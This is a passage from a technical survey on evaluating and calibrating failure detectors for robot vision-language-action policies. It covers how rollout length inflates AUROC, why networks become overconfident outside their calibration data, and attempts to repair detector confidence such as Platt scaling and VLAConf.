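Lower scores are better. The constant monitor scores 0.221. The monitor in the table scores 0.197 if we assign each rollout its bin's mean probability, so it does better despite its worse calibration.

ECE is also unreliable in small samples. If a bin holds ten rollouts that each have a 50% chance of failing, the observed failure rate will differ from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated monitor tested on 30 robot rollouts can therefore appear badly calibrated.

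The evaluator also has to choose when to read the probability. Taking each rollout's highest value, as an AUROC calculation often does, gives misleading results. A well-calibrated probability should approach 1 as a failure becomes certain, so nearly all rollouts that never exceeded 0.6 would be successes.

*SAFE* lists AUROC, TPR, FPR, balanced accuracy and detection time as its measures. None of these tests whether predicted probabilities match observed failure rates, so they don't justify reading a score of 0.9 from its LSTM version as a 90% chance of failure.

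### When episode length reveals the outcome

In many simulated benchmarks, a rollout stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one continues to the step limit. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured how much this affects a detector's apparent accuracy. They ran OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts action chunks, 500 times on LIBERO-Spatial. Successful rollouts took a median of 13 predictions and failed ones took 28. The number of predictions alone distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000.

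They then scored four detectors on the same rollouts. Three measure how much the proposed actions change when the instruction is reworded, the image is slightly altered or noise is added to the policy's activations. The fourth, a variant of ACC, measures how much the policy revises its plan from one prediction to the next. The first two columns of results come from these 500 rollouts. The last column comes from another 500, made harder by an extra mug in the scene.

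| Detector | Whole rollout | First five predictions | First five, with extra mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| Altered image | 0.959 | 0.444 | 0.512 |
| Noise in activations | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.509 |
| Revised plan | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.524 |

Every rollout lasted at least five predictions, so length could no longer separate successes from failures, and the near-perfect results disappeared. The first test had only 14 failures, which Li and colleagues give as the reason for its inconclusive results. The test with the extra mug had 51 failures. In that test, only the reworded instructions did better than chance, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.68, and catching 80% of the failures would have meant flagging 68% of the successes.

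When failed rollouts are longer than successful ones, the difference in length can inflate a detector's AUROC. Suppose a detector outputs independent random numbers, and the evaluator takes the highest one from each rollout. If failed rollouts have 28 steps and successful ones have 13, the failed rollout has the higher maximum with probability 28/41, so a detector with no information would have an AUROC of about 0.68. If the score is a running sum of positive numbers, the AUROC can approach 1.

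Using only the first five predictions is a hard test because some failures start later, such as a mug that slips at the tenth. Li and colleagues therefore also compute a risk-set AUROC, a method from survival analysis that compares only the rollouts still running at each prediction t, using the evidence up to t. In the test with the extra mug, the other three detectors performed at chance for the first seven predictions. They became informative from about the eighth, and by the twelfth the activation and plan-revision detectors had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.79. The detectors therefore responded to something other than rollout length, but only when a typical successful run was almost over. The figures for these later predictions come from 85 to 175 rollouts, many of them unusually slow successes.

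A monitor can use elapsed time to detect failures, since a robot that is still reaching for a mug after twice the normal duration is probably failing. A timer set just beyond the longest successful run can detect such failures without any learning. A learned detector therefore has to improve on this timer, either by warning earlier or by catching failures in runs that end before the timer expires.

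*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) finds the same effect when choosing which demonstrations to train on. Bedi recorded 80 simulated attempts to carry a bowl to a plate. In 64 of them, the gripper opened too early. These ran to the limit of 500 steps, while the 16 good ones ended after about 325. Path length and four other quality scores separated the two groups perfectly, with AUROCs of 1.000. Bedi then cut every recording to 324 steps, which still left the early release visible in 91% of the defective ones. The AUROC for path length fell to 0.500, and those for the other four scores fell to between 0.440 and 0.761. A score based on when the gripper opened fell least, from 0.957 to 0.804. The study covers one task and one deliberately introduced defect, and it scores finished recordings, so its numbers don't transfer to live monitors. Live monitors can still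 be tested for the effect in the same way, by comparing their AUROCs before and after recordings are cut to equal length.

Li and colleagues say they have not checked whether other papers' detectors benefit from rollout length in the same way. This varies between papers. *SAFE* computes its AUROC from the highest score in each rollout, but on LIBERO-10 it cuts rollouts to the length of the shortest one for the same task, which removes differences in length within a task but not between tasks. Suppose one task is cut off at 100 steps and fails 20% of the time, and another is cut off at 200 steps and fails 80% of the time. A score that rises by 1 at every step would have an AUROC of 0.80 if the evaluator pooled equal numbers of rollouts from both tasks.

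Zhu and colleagues' test at step 60 avoids the problem because every rollout was still running at that point. The shorter window that Römer and colleagues used for STAC reduces the problem. VLA-FAIL's measures count an alarm at any step, so longer rollouts have more chances to trigger one. Its AUCPDT measure limits how much a detector gains from mainly tracking duration, since such a detector will raise its alarms late.

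### Small, staged and interrupted tests

Tests on real robots rarely contain enough rollouts for precise results. Even with 30 failures per task, as in *SAFE*, a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Ahmed and colleagues had 8 successes per task, too few to estimate a false-positive rate precisely.

A reported interval can also leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing on few rollouts. Seligmann and colleagues ran their detectors three times on the same rollouts, and their 95% intervals appear to cover only the variation between those runs. In a task of stacking T-shaped blocks with X-VLA, every detector has a false-positive rate of 0% at its calibrated threshold. But the accuracy figures in the same table imply that only about one successful rollout was left for this test after calibration, so the true rate could be almost anything.

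Experimenters sometimes stage failures because waiting for natural ones takes too long. Staged failures tend to be ones people can think of and perform, such as dropping an object in full view. In FailBench, the 13 detectors averaged 72% balanced accuracy on the source with staged mistakes and 52% on contact-rich assembly, though the tasks also differ, so staging may explain only part of the gap. Collecting equal numbers of successes and failures, as *SAFE* did, makes alarms look more reliable than they would be with a policy that seldom fails, although it doesn't affect the TPR or FPR.

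Operators often stop a robot soon after something goes wrong, to protect it and the objects around it. The recording then contains little of the failure, as in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. If a detector would have raised an alarm three seconds after the stop, the result counts as a miss. Stopping early can also reverse the length effect, because failed rollouts may end before successful ones. A detector that rates each rollout by its maximum score will then seem worse than it is.

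Tuning a detector on the test tasks makes it seem better than it is. Seligmann and colleagues chose ACC's smoothing and minimum speed using the cups task and one of the four LIBERO-Plus task sets, and they include both the task and the task set in their results. The cups task is also one of those they highlight for VLA-FAIL's early and precise detection. They kept the same settings for the other real tasks, so those results are the better guide to performance on a new task.

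### What an evaluation should report

In their survey of robot safety, Kim and colleagues separate formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and warn against treating a general improvement in capability as direct evidence of safety. A high AUROC is not direct evidence of safety either, because a detector can rank failures well without making the robot safer. In Bedi's study, the score with the highest AUROC after truncation selected demonstrations that produced a policy with a 13% success rate, while a score with an AUROC of 0.638 led to a policy with a 90% success rate.

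A trustworthy evaluation of a failure detector should report at least the following:

- The number of successes and failures for each task, with intervals that reflect those numbers. Readers also need to know which failures were staged and when operators stopped a run.
- The AUROC at several fixed times, computed only on rollouts still running, and the results of a simple timer on the same rollouts.
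- The TPR and FPR at a threshold fixed in advance on separate rollouts, for each task as well as overall.
- Detection times that count missed failures, at the same threshold as the false-positive rate. If the evaluation uses failure onsets, it should state the rule for marking them.
- The Brier score and a table of stated and observed failure rates, with the number of rollouts in each bin, if anyone is meant to read the score as a probability.
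- Which tasks the researchers used for tuning.
- What happened after the alarms. A comparison of dropped mugs, completed tasks and human interventions with and without the monitor would show whether it helps.

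## Why confidence goes wrong outside the calibration range

An evaluation can report everything on this list and still describe a detector only under the conditions of its test rollouts. The usual argument for expecting overconfidence under other conditions has four premises:

1. The training data determine a detector's output only for inputs that resemble the data.
2. For all other inputs, the mathematical form of the detector determines the output.
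3. Common forms give extreme outputs there, so the detector appears very sure.
4. The engineer chose the threshold, or the mapping from score to probability, using scores from inside the calibration range.

All the premises hold quite generally except the one about extreme outputs. Whether a detector produces extreme outputs depends on its type and on what has changed, and these outputs can cause false alarms as well as false reassurance.

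### A detector with one input

Suppose a detector measures how far the mug tilts in the gripper. On its scale, 0 is upright, 1 is the largest tilt to the right in any calibration rollout, and negative values are tilts to the left, which never occurred. A logistic regression fitted to these rollouts gives the failure risk p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)), with the logit ℓ = −2 + 4x

| Tilt x | Logit | Failure risk | Data nearby |
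|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −10 | 0.005% | No |
| 0 | −2 | 12% | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 99.995% | No |

Inside the calibration range, the predicted risk stays between 12% and 88%. At x = −2, the mug leans twice as far as in any calibration rollout, but to the left. The detector predicts a spill risk of about 1 in 22,000, even though the mug is probably about to spill. At x = 3, the detector is probably right, but it has no calibration data there either.

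Other formulas fit the same rollouts equally well. Replacing x with |x| changes nothing between 0 and 1 but gives a risk of 99.8% at x = −2. Holding the logit at −2 for all negative tilts gives 12%. All three versions make the same predictions for every calibration rollout, so no test inside the range can show which one is right. An engineer who knows that mugs spill on both sides would choose |x|, but there is no such obvious choice for a network with thousands of inputs.

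*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) describes the same behaviour in ordinary neural classifiers. Their confidence depends on an input's distance from the decision boundary, not its distance from the training data. In the example, the boundary is at x = 0.5, and the detector's confidence increases as x moves away from it in either direction.

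### What training leaves open

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, show that training leaves a similar choice open in large networks. They studied normalizing flows, which are related to the model behind the logpZO score. Training raises the probability density that a flow assigns to the training images. Because a density must integrate to 1, this should lower the density elsewhere. But unless the flow fits perfectly, some probability remains outside the training data, and moving it from one unfamiliar region to another doesn't change the fit. The architecture and training procedure determine where it ends up.

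When Kirichenko and colleagues trained normalizing flows to tell two sets of images apart, the flows could give one set a high density and the other a low one. The networks were therefore able to make the distinction, but ordinary training didn't teach them to.

Networks handle many new inputs correctly, and some failure probes beat chance on tasks absent from their training data. This is compatible with the first premise, because a new task can resemble the old ones in the features that matter. A list of the tasks and scenes used for calibration is therefore only a rough guide to where a detector has relevant data.

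### When ReLU networks become certain

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks extrapolates like the tilt detector. A ReLU is a unit that outputs max(0, t), so it passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. In each region r, it computes a linear function plus a constant:

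f(x) = V_r x + a_r

The output f has one entry per class, such as "success" and "failure", and the softmax function turns these entries into confidences that sum to 1. The theorem assumes that no matrix V_r has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a scaling factor α > 0 and a class k such that

softmax_k(f(αx)) ≥ 1 − ε

The confidence also tends to 1 as α grows.

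The proof follows a straight line from the origin through x. The regions are convex and finite in number, so beyond some point the line stays in a single region. There, the gap between the outputs for two classes is

α(v₁ − v₂)·x + (a₁ − a₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the classes' rows in V_r. Unless (v₁ − v₂)·x is exactly zero, the gap grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%. The slopes in that outermost region decide which class wins, even if the region contains no training data.

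The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and average or max pooling. It doesn't cover a probe with an LSTM, whose memory outputs lie between −1 and 1 and therefore limit the logit. This limit may not help much, because with 256 memory units and output weights of 0.1, the logit can still reach 25.6. In the tilt example, a logit of 10 gave 99.995%.

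The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It also doesn't directly apply to a probe if a normalisation layer fixes the scale of the probe's input activations.

Their experiments show that bounded inputs can still produce high confidence. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. After they brought the enlarged values back into the valid pixel range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

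Overconfidence was milder with natural images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images and 80.0% on images of house numbers. Confidence therefore helped distinguish the two sets, with an AUROC of 0.85. But house numbers don't belong to any of the ten classes, so 80% was still far too high.

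### Networks that fall back on the average

Unfamiliar inputs don't always make a network more certain. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended towards a constant that was close to the best prediction possible without the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that best prediction is each class's share of the training data.

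Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the activations. A trained layer responds mainly to the few directions in which the training activations vary. An unfamiliar input produces activations that lie partly outside those directions, so the activations shrink from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output. The pattern failed for some inputs, including adversarial ones, deliberately altered to mislead the network. Kang and colleagues don't claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

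The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to an input that keeps growing, while the inputs that Kang and colleagues tested, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches, produced smaller activations in the later layers. The 80% confidence on house numbers also shows that a network may revert only partially, since full reversion would give each of the ten classes about 10%.

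Predicting the average failure rate from the training data isn't necessarily cautious. If 10% of the training rollouts had failed, the detector's predicted risk would move towards 10% in an unfamiliar scene, which an operator would read as fairly safe. If half had failed, it would move towards 50%, which is still below an alarm threshold of 70%. Neither prediction is extreme, but both are too low if the policy fails in most rollouts in the new scene.

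The tendency could help the world-model monitor from Ward and colleagues, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next observation. Kang and colleagues found that networks trained to predict both gave larger variances for less familiar inputs. If a world model did the same, the monitor's uncertainty score would rise, but Kang and colleagues didn't test world models.

### When the encoder removes the difference

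Many detectors score the output of an encoder φ, which compresses the observation o into a list of features:

s = h(φ(o))

Feature collapse occurs when the encoder gives a new observation the same features as a familiar one. Both observations then get the same score whatever function h the engineer chooses, so recalibrating h can't separate them.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a network trained to classify can discard much of its input, because relying on a few cues may work best on the training data. If every demonstration used the same red mug, the policy could fit them just as well with an encoder that ignores colour. The detector would then give a blue mug the same score as the red one.

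van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, measured how much this can matter. They put a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, on top of a neural encoder. With an ordinary encoder trained on CIFAR-10, one version separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.498, which is no better than chance. It still classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its accuracy gave no hint of the problem.

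With a different encoder, which had to preserve distances approximately, the AUROC rose to 0.959. For some constant L, such an encoder satisfies

d(o, o′)/L ≤ d(φ(o), φ(o′)) ≤ L·d(o, o′)

The left side prevents two distant observations from getting nearly the same features, and the right side keeps small changes in the image from causing large changes in the features. The two encoders also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement. In a second version of the model, the AUROC rose only from 0.876 to 0.958.

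*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that some features still collapsed when training instead required the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct the image. It also warns that features irrelevant to the task can introduce misleading correlations, so keeping more information has a drawback.

An engineer who has examples of unfamiliar inputs can check whether they have collapsed onto familiar features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) compares histograms of how densely the training features surround familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the histograms don't overlap, none of the tested inputs has collapsed. Overlap suggests collapse but doesn't prove it, because two inputs can have equal densities in different parts of the feature space.

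These experiments used image classifiers, and a robot policy's encoder can have the opposite problem. In the test with resized boxes, distance in the policy's features was so sensitive to the change that it flagged every run. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that a policy's deeper features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, which makes them hard for a small probe to use and limits how well the probe transfers to other tasks. A change that the policy can handle may therefore shift the probe's score.

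### Density models that prefer unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that flows trained on one set of images gave a high density to unfamiliar images, which a density-based detector should give a low density. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
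|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | House numbers, 2.389 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | Handwritten digits, 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the average advantage of a house-number image was about 3,300 bits in total. Two other types of density model also gave the unfamiliar images higher density, and averaging five flows didn't help. A flow trained on house numbers, however, didn't give the photographs higher density. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single uniform colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per colour value.

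Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the colour values. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as the photographs but vary less, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution, where the density is higher. The Gaussian noise behind the logpZO score is also densest at the centre, but in 274 dimensions nearly every sample has a squared length close to 274. A point with a squared length of 50 therefore has a higher density than practically any real sample, although such a point almost never occurs.

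The logpZO score is this squared length, and only high scores trigger an alarm. An unfamiliar observation that the flow maps to a squared length of 50 would therefore look exceptionally safe.

logpZO does leave out the term that caused the trouble in Nalisnick and colleagues' main flow. There, the Gaussian part of the density rated house numbers slightly lower than photographs, but the term for stretching and compression reversed the order. However, flows in which that term was the same for every image also preferred house numbers, so leaving it out isn't a general cure. Using more compact inputs may help, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows detected unfamiliar images better when they learned from high-level features instead of pixels.

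Kirichenko and colleagues also explain that a flow can assign an image a high density by predicting some pixels from their neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any image, so a flow trained on clothing can predict the pixels of a handwritten digit just as well, without having learned anything specific to clothing.

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain why the models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high density. The probability of a region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume. If one region has 1,000 times the density of another but a billionth of the volume, it has only a millionth of the probability. Simple images can occupy such a tiny volume because they vary in fewer ways. Kamkari and colleagues therefore propose a detector that accepts an image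 as familiar only if its density is high and the model allows enough directions of variation around it.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) argues that even a model that fits its training data perfectly could fail. If new data follow a distribution q and the model's density is p, the average log-density is

E_q[log p] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The divergence KL(q‖p) measures how badly the model fits the new data, and the entropy H(q) measures how varied those data are. If the data vary little, their low entropy can outweigh a large mismatch. These explanations overlap, and *Resultant* (2024) still calls the problem unresolved.

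For a robot, the worrying changes are those that make images plainer. Nalisnick and colleagues raised the estimated density of both photographs and images of house numbers by shifting their colours towards grey. A monitor that estimates the density of raw camera images could therefore rate the view through a fogged lens as more normal than the view through a clear one.

### Scores move and the threshold stays

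Even if a score still carries some information after a change, the old threshold may no longer suit it. Suppose the scores of successful rollouts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of failed rollouts follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of successes and 91% of failures. The table shows what happens if the means shift but the threshold stays the same.

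| Change | Success mean | Failure mean | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 5% | 91% | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by 2 | 2 | 5 | 64% | >99.9% | 0.98 |
| All scores fall by 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.01% | 26% | 0.98 |
| Both means move to 1 | 1 | 1 | 26% | 26% | 0.50 |

If all scores rise, the operator gets many false alarms. If they all fall, the monitor raises almost no alarms and misses three quarters of the failures. A new threshold would fix both problems, because the ranking of the rollouts hasn't changed. When both means move to 1, the alarms contain no information and no threshold can help. The conformal bound on false alarms isn't guaranteed under any of these changes, because the new rollouts aren't exchangeable with the calibration rollouts.

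Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (*SAFECAST*, 2026) warn that thresholds set under the original conditions can delay a probe's warnings as well as suppress them. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a change in the robot's speed can misalign a time-varying threshold with the scores. A constant threshold avoids that problem but does not correct any of the errors in the table.

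### One temperature for every input

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfident probabilities. It divides the logit by a single number T, which the engineer fits on calibration data:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ/T))

In the tilt example, T = 2 would narrow the risks inside the calibration range from 12–88% to 27–73%, but the risk at x = 3 would still be 99.3%. Reducing that risk to 88% takes T = 5, which puts every risk inside the range between 40% and 60% and makes the estimates nearly uninformative for the rollouts the detector was built for. No temperature helps at x = −2, because dividing a negative logit by a positive number leaves it negative, so the risk stays below 50%.

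Hein and colleagues make the same point about ReLU networks, whose confidence still approaches 100% as the input grows, with any fixed temperature. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes relying on a single number as a weakness when conditions change.

Better-calibrated probabilities don't necessarily make errors easier to spot, even under familiar conditions. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested several calibration methods on image classifiers, including label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities. For one network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones was 0.908 without label smoothing and 0.819 with it. Temperature scaling didn't improve the separation either. It can't do so in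 a detector with a single logit, because dividing every input's logit by the same number leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

### A different failure rate

Probabilities can go wrong even if every score keeps its meaning. Suppose successful and failed rollouts produce the same scores as before, but the policy now fails more or less often. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure change by the same factor as the overall failure odds:

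new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Here π is the failure rate in the calibration data and π′ is the new one.

| Failure rate in calibration | New failure rate | Stated risk | Correct risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 70% | 21% |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 42% |

The first row could describe a detector that was calibrated on equal numbers of successes and failures and then used with a reliable policy, so it overestimates the risk of failure. In the second row, the detector underestimates the risk because a policy that used to fail rarely now has to handle slippery mugs and fails more often. The TPR and FPR at a fixed threshold stay the same in both cases, so testing only the alarms wouldn't reveal the error.

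The correction is simple if the engineer knows the new failure rate and only the rate has changed. Slippery mugs would probably change the scores too, and then the formula would no longer give the correct risk.

### False alarms or silence

The strongest objection to the four-premise argument is that many detectors raise too many alarms in unfamiliar conditions, rather than too few. Römer and colleagues observe that detectors based only on novelty flag any new situation, even one the policy can handle, as happened with the resized boxes.

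Extrapolation can cause this error too. If both networks in random network distillation are ReLU networks, each is eventually linear along a line away from the origin. The distance between their outputs, which is used as the novelty score, therefore normally grows without limit and triggers an alarm. In a classifier, the same growth produces certainty about one class, which may be "success".

The table lists the error to expect from each design. These are tendencies inferred from the mechanisms and tests described so far, and a particular change can have the opposite effect.

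| Detector design | Effect of unfamiliar conditions | More likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the observation | The score rises with visible changes, including harmless ones | False alarms |
| Novelty after feature collapse | The score stays low because the encoder has removed the change | Missed failures |
| Density of raw images | Plain, dark or blurred images can look normal | Missed failures |
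| Probe trained on labelled failures | The risk becomes extreme in either direction or drifts towards the training average | Either |
| Disagreement between sampled actions | The score stays low if the policy is consistently wrong | Missed failures |
| World-model uncertainty | The score can rise after a harmless change | False alarms |
| Vision-language judge | The verdict can be nearly the same for every run | Either |

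A missed failure can break the mug, while an operator who gets an alarm in every run will soon stop checking the alarms. Both errors can occur in a single rollout. If someone replaces the tablecloth and the robot then picks up the wrong mug, a novelty monitor may raise an alarm because of the cloth. An operator who sees that the cloth is harmless may then dismiss the alarm and let the robot continue with the wrong mug.

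## Detectors tested under changed conditions, and attempts to repair their confidence

Researchers have tried several ways to make a detector's confidence more reliable when conditions change. A repair can let the detector work under conditions that no calibration rollout covered, or it may require the engineer to collect new rollouts each time conditions change. The second kind is often worthwhile, but it gives no protection when an unexpected change first occurs.

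### The policy's own confidence

OpenVLA describes an action with seven tokens, six for the arm's movement and one for the gripper. For each token, it computes the probability of every possible value and picks the most probable one. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the seven selected probabilities and treat the result as the policy's confidence that the rollout will succeed:

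c = (1/7) Σ_d max_k p_{d,k}

Here p_{d,k} is the probability of value k for token d. Training only teaches the policy to predict the demonstrator's next action, so c need not match the success rate. Zollo and Zemel reasoned that a policy is usually more confident in its next action in familiar states, where it also succeeds more often, and tested how far this holds.

They ran four VLAs on LIBERO, with 500 rollouts per task set, and recorded each model's confidence before the robot moved. The table shows the results for OpenVLA. For comparison, the last column gives the Brier score of a forecast that predicts the task set's overall success rate for every rollout.

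| Task set | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

Predicting the task set's actual success rate for every rollout does better than using OpenVLA's early confidence on all four sets, although an engineer would know that rate only after the test. Nearly all the calibration error appears to be overconfidence, since OpenVLA's average confidence stayed between 91% and 94% while its success rate fell from 88% to 53%. The early confidence also contained little information about which rollouts would fail, as the Brier score generally changed little when Zollo and Zemel replaced each rollout's confidence with the average for its task set.

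A policy can also be underconfident. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of the Spatial rollouts but had an ECE of 0.162. Only 2.8% of the rollouts failed, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of that error. Zollo and Zemel suggest that UniVLA's probabilities match success less closely because its tokens stand for compressed actions instead of particular movements.

On three task sets, the calibration error of OpenVLA's confidence fell sharply until about halfway through the rollout, where the gap between successful and failed runs was widest, then levelled off or rose again. A policy can assign high confidence to its next movement even after the task has become impossible, for example when the arm has dropped the mug but continues towards the shelf. A live monitor would have to estimate the halfway point, since the length of the rollout isn't known in advance.

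Zollo and Zemel tried two repairs. One, the prompt ensemble, averages the policy's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still follows the original. On Spatial, this reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053, but its Brier score only fell from 0.150 to 0.145. The ensemble therefore mainly corrected the average level of confidence and did little to help it separate successful runs from failed ones. For MolmoAct, another of the four policies, ECE rose slightly. Only 13% of the rewordings led the policy to predict exactly the same first arm movement as the original instruction, though the differences were usually small.

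Their other repair is a version of Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a shift to rollouts with known outcomes. The shift lets it turn a confidence above 50% into one below 50%, which temperature scaling can't do. Zollo and Zemel found that ECE differed by up to a factor of two between action dimensions, so they fitted a separate slope a_d and shift b_d for each:

p = (1/7) Σ_d σ(a_d m_d + b_d)

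Here m_d is the selected probability in dimension d, and σ is the sigmoid function. In some cases, this lowered ECE by almost 20% compared with ordinary Platt scaling.

Each test used 20% of a task set's rollouts to fit the correction and the rest to evaluate it, so the results don't show whether the correction works on other task sets. OpenVLA's raw confidence seems to be about as high on LIBERO-10 as on Spatial. A correction fitted on Spatial would therefore give LIBERO-10 rollouts a success probability of roughly 83%, although only 53% succeed. Platt scaling improves the probabilities within the calibration range but doesn't extend that range.

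### Separating familiarity from success

Policies such as π0.5 generate continuous movements, so they have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how familiar the policy's internal state is, then uses labelled outcomes to convert that familiarity into a probability of success.

The familiarity score comes from a coin-flip network trained only on successful demonstrations. Each demonstration step is assigned a random list of 64 values, each +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict this list from the policy's activations, the robot's state and the step number. If the same situation occurs n times, it has n random lists, and the best prediction is their average. The positive and negative values partly cancel, so the square of each value in that average is expected to be 1/n. This is 1 for a situation that occurred once and 0.01 for one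 that occurred 100 times. A large output therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation.

Platt scaling converts the highest score so far, u, into a probability of success:

p = σ(−αu + β), with α ≥ 0

The demonstrations determine u, and rollouts with known outcomes determine α and β. Fitting α and β to these outcomes estimates how much a given degree of unfamiliarity matters, so unfamiliarity is not itself treated as failure. The constraint on α still assumes that greater unfamiliarity never makes success more likely.

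The next table gives results for π0.5 halfway through its rollouts, averaged over three LIBERO task sets. DeepSVDD is another novelty score trained on successful demonstrations.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

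VLAConf ranks failures best, but rollout length may explain part of its lead. Huang and colleagues define the halfway point of a successful run by when it succeeded, and they acknowledge that this makes the results retrospective. If a successful run takes 120 steps and a failed one takes 300, the halfway scores come from steps 60 and 150. Step 150 may look unfamiliar only because few demonstrations last that long. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, the Brier score improved from 0.089 before the run to 0.007 halfway through, but it stayed at 0.097 in a version without the step number. They conclude that the confidence score must account for the stage of the task, but the same pattern would appear if the step number revealed the rollout's length.

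The VLAConf paper also tests its method on LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, which alter objects, positions, cameras, lighting and other conditions. For π0.5, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.020 on LIBERO-Pro and 0.043 on LIBERO-Plus, but this was after refitting the Platt scaling on labelled rollouts from each altered task set. The results show that the familiarity score remained useful after recalibration, but they don't show that the original probabilities would have stayed accurate. Refitting shifts the calibration range to the new conditions, and each shift requires new labelled rollouts.

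Even the refitted probabilities could be badly wrong. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of rollouts under LIBERO-Pro's "semantic" changes. VLAConf's negative log-likelihood, which averages −log of the probability given to what happened, was 0.94, while a constant forecast of 96.6% would have scored 0.15. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.0341, almost exactly the failure rate, which suggests that it gave practically every rollout a 100% chance of success. The average penalty per failure would then be about 28, which corresponds to a stated failure risk of one in a trillion, probably the smallest value the software allowed.

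The real-robot results are weak too. Huang and colleagues consider the confidence informative, but in their 151 rollouts of three tasks, its Brier score was worse on every task than that of a constant forecast equal to the task's success rate would have been. The scores were 0.053 against 0.038 for placing a cup, 0.155 against 0.153 for putting a toy duck in a cooker, and 0.271 against 0.250 for folding a towel.

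A simulated test of human-style assistance was more encouraging. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of 300 rollouts without help. When a stronger policy briefly took over in the 10% of rollouts that VLAConf rated riskiest, success rose to 94.7%. Helping a similar number of randomly chosen rollouts gave 89.7%. However, the ranking used scores from complete runs, which a live monitor wouldn't have.

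### Adding altered rollouts in advance

An engineer who expects certain changes can include them in the detector's data before deployment. SAFECAST, by Rajaprakash and colleagues, does this for a SAFE-style probe of the policy's activations. They put distracting objects in the scene or reword the instruction, run the policy again, and add the resulting rollouts to the probe's training data, its calibration data or both. They need new rollouts because a change in the scene can change the robot's actions and the outcome.

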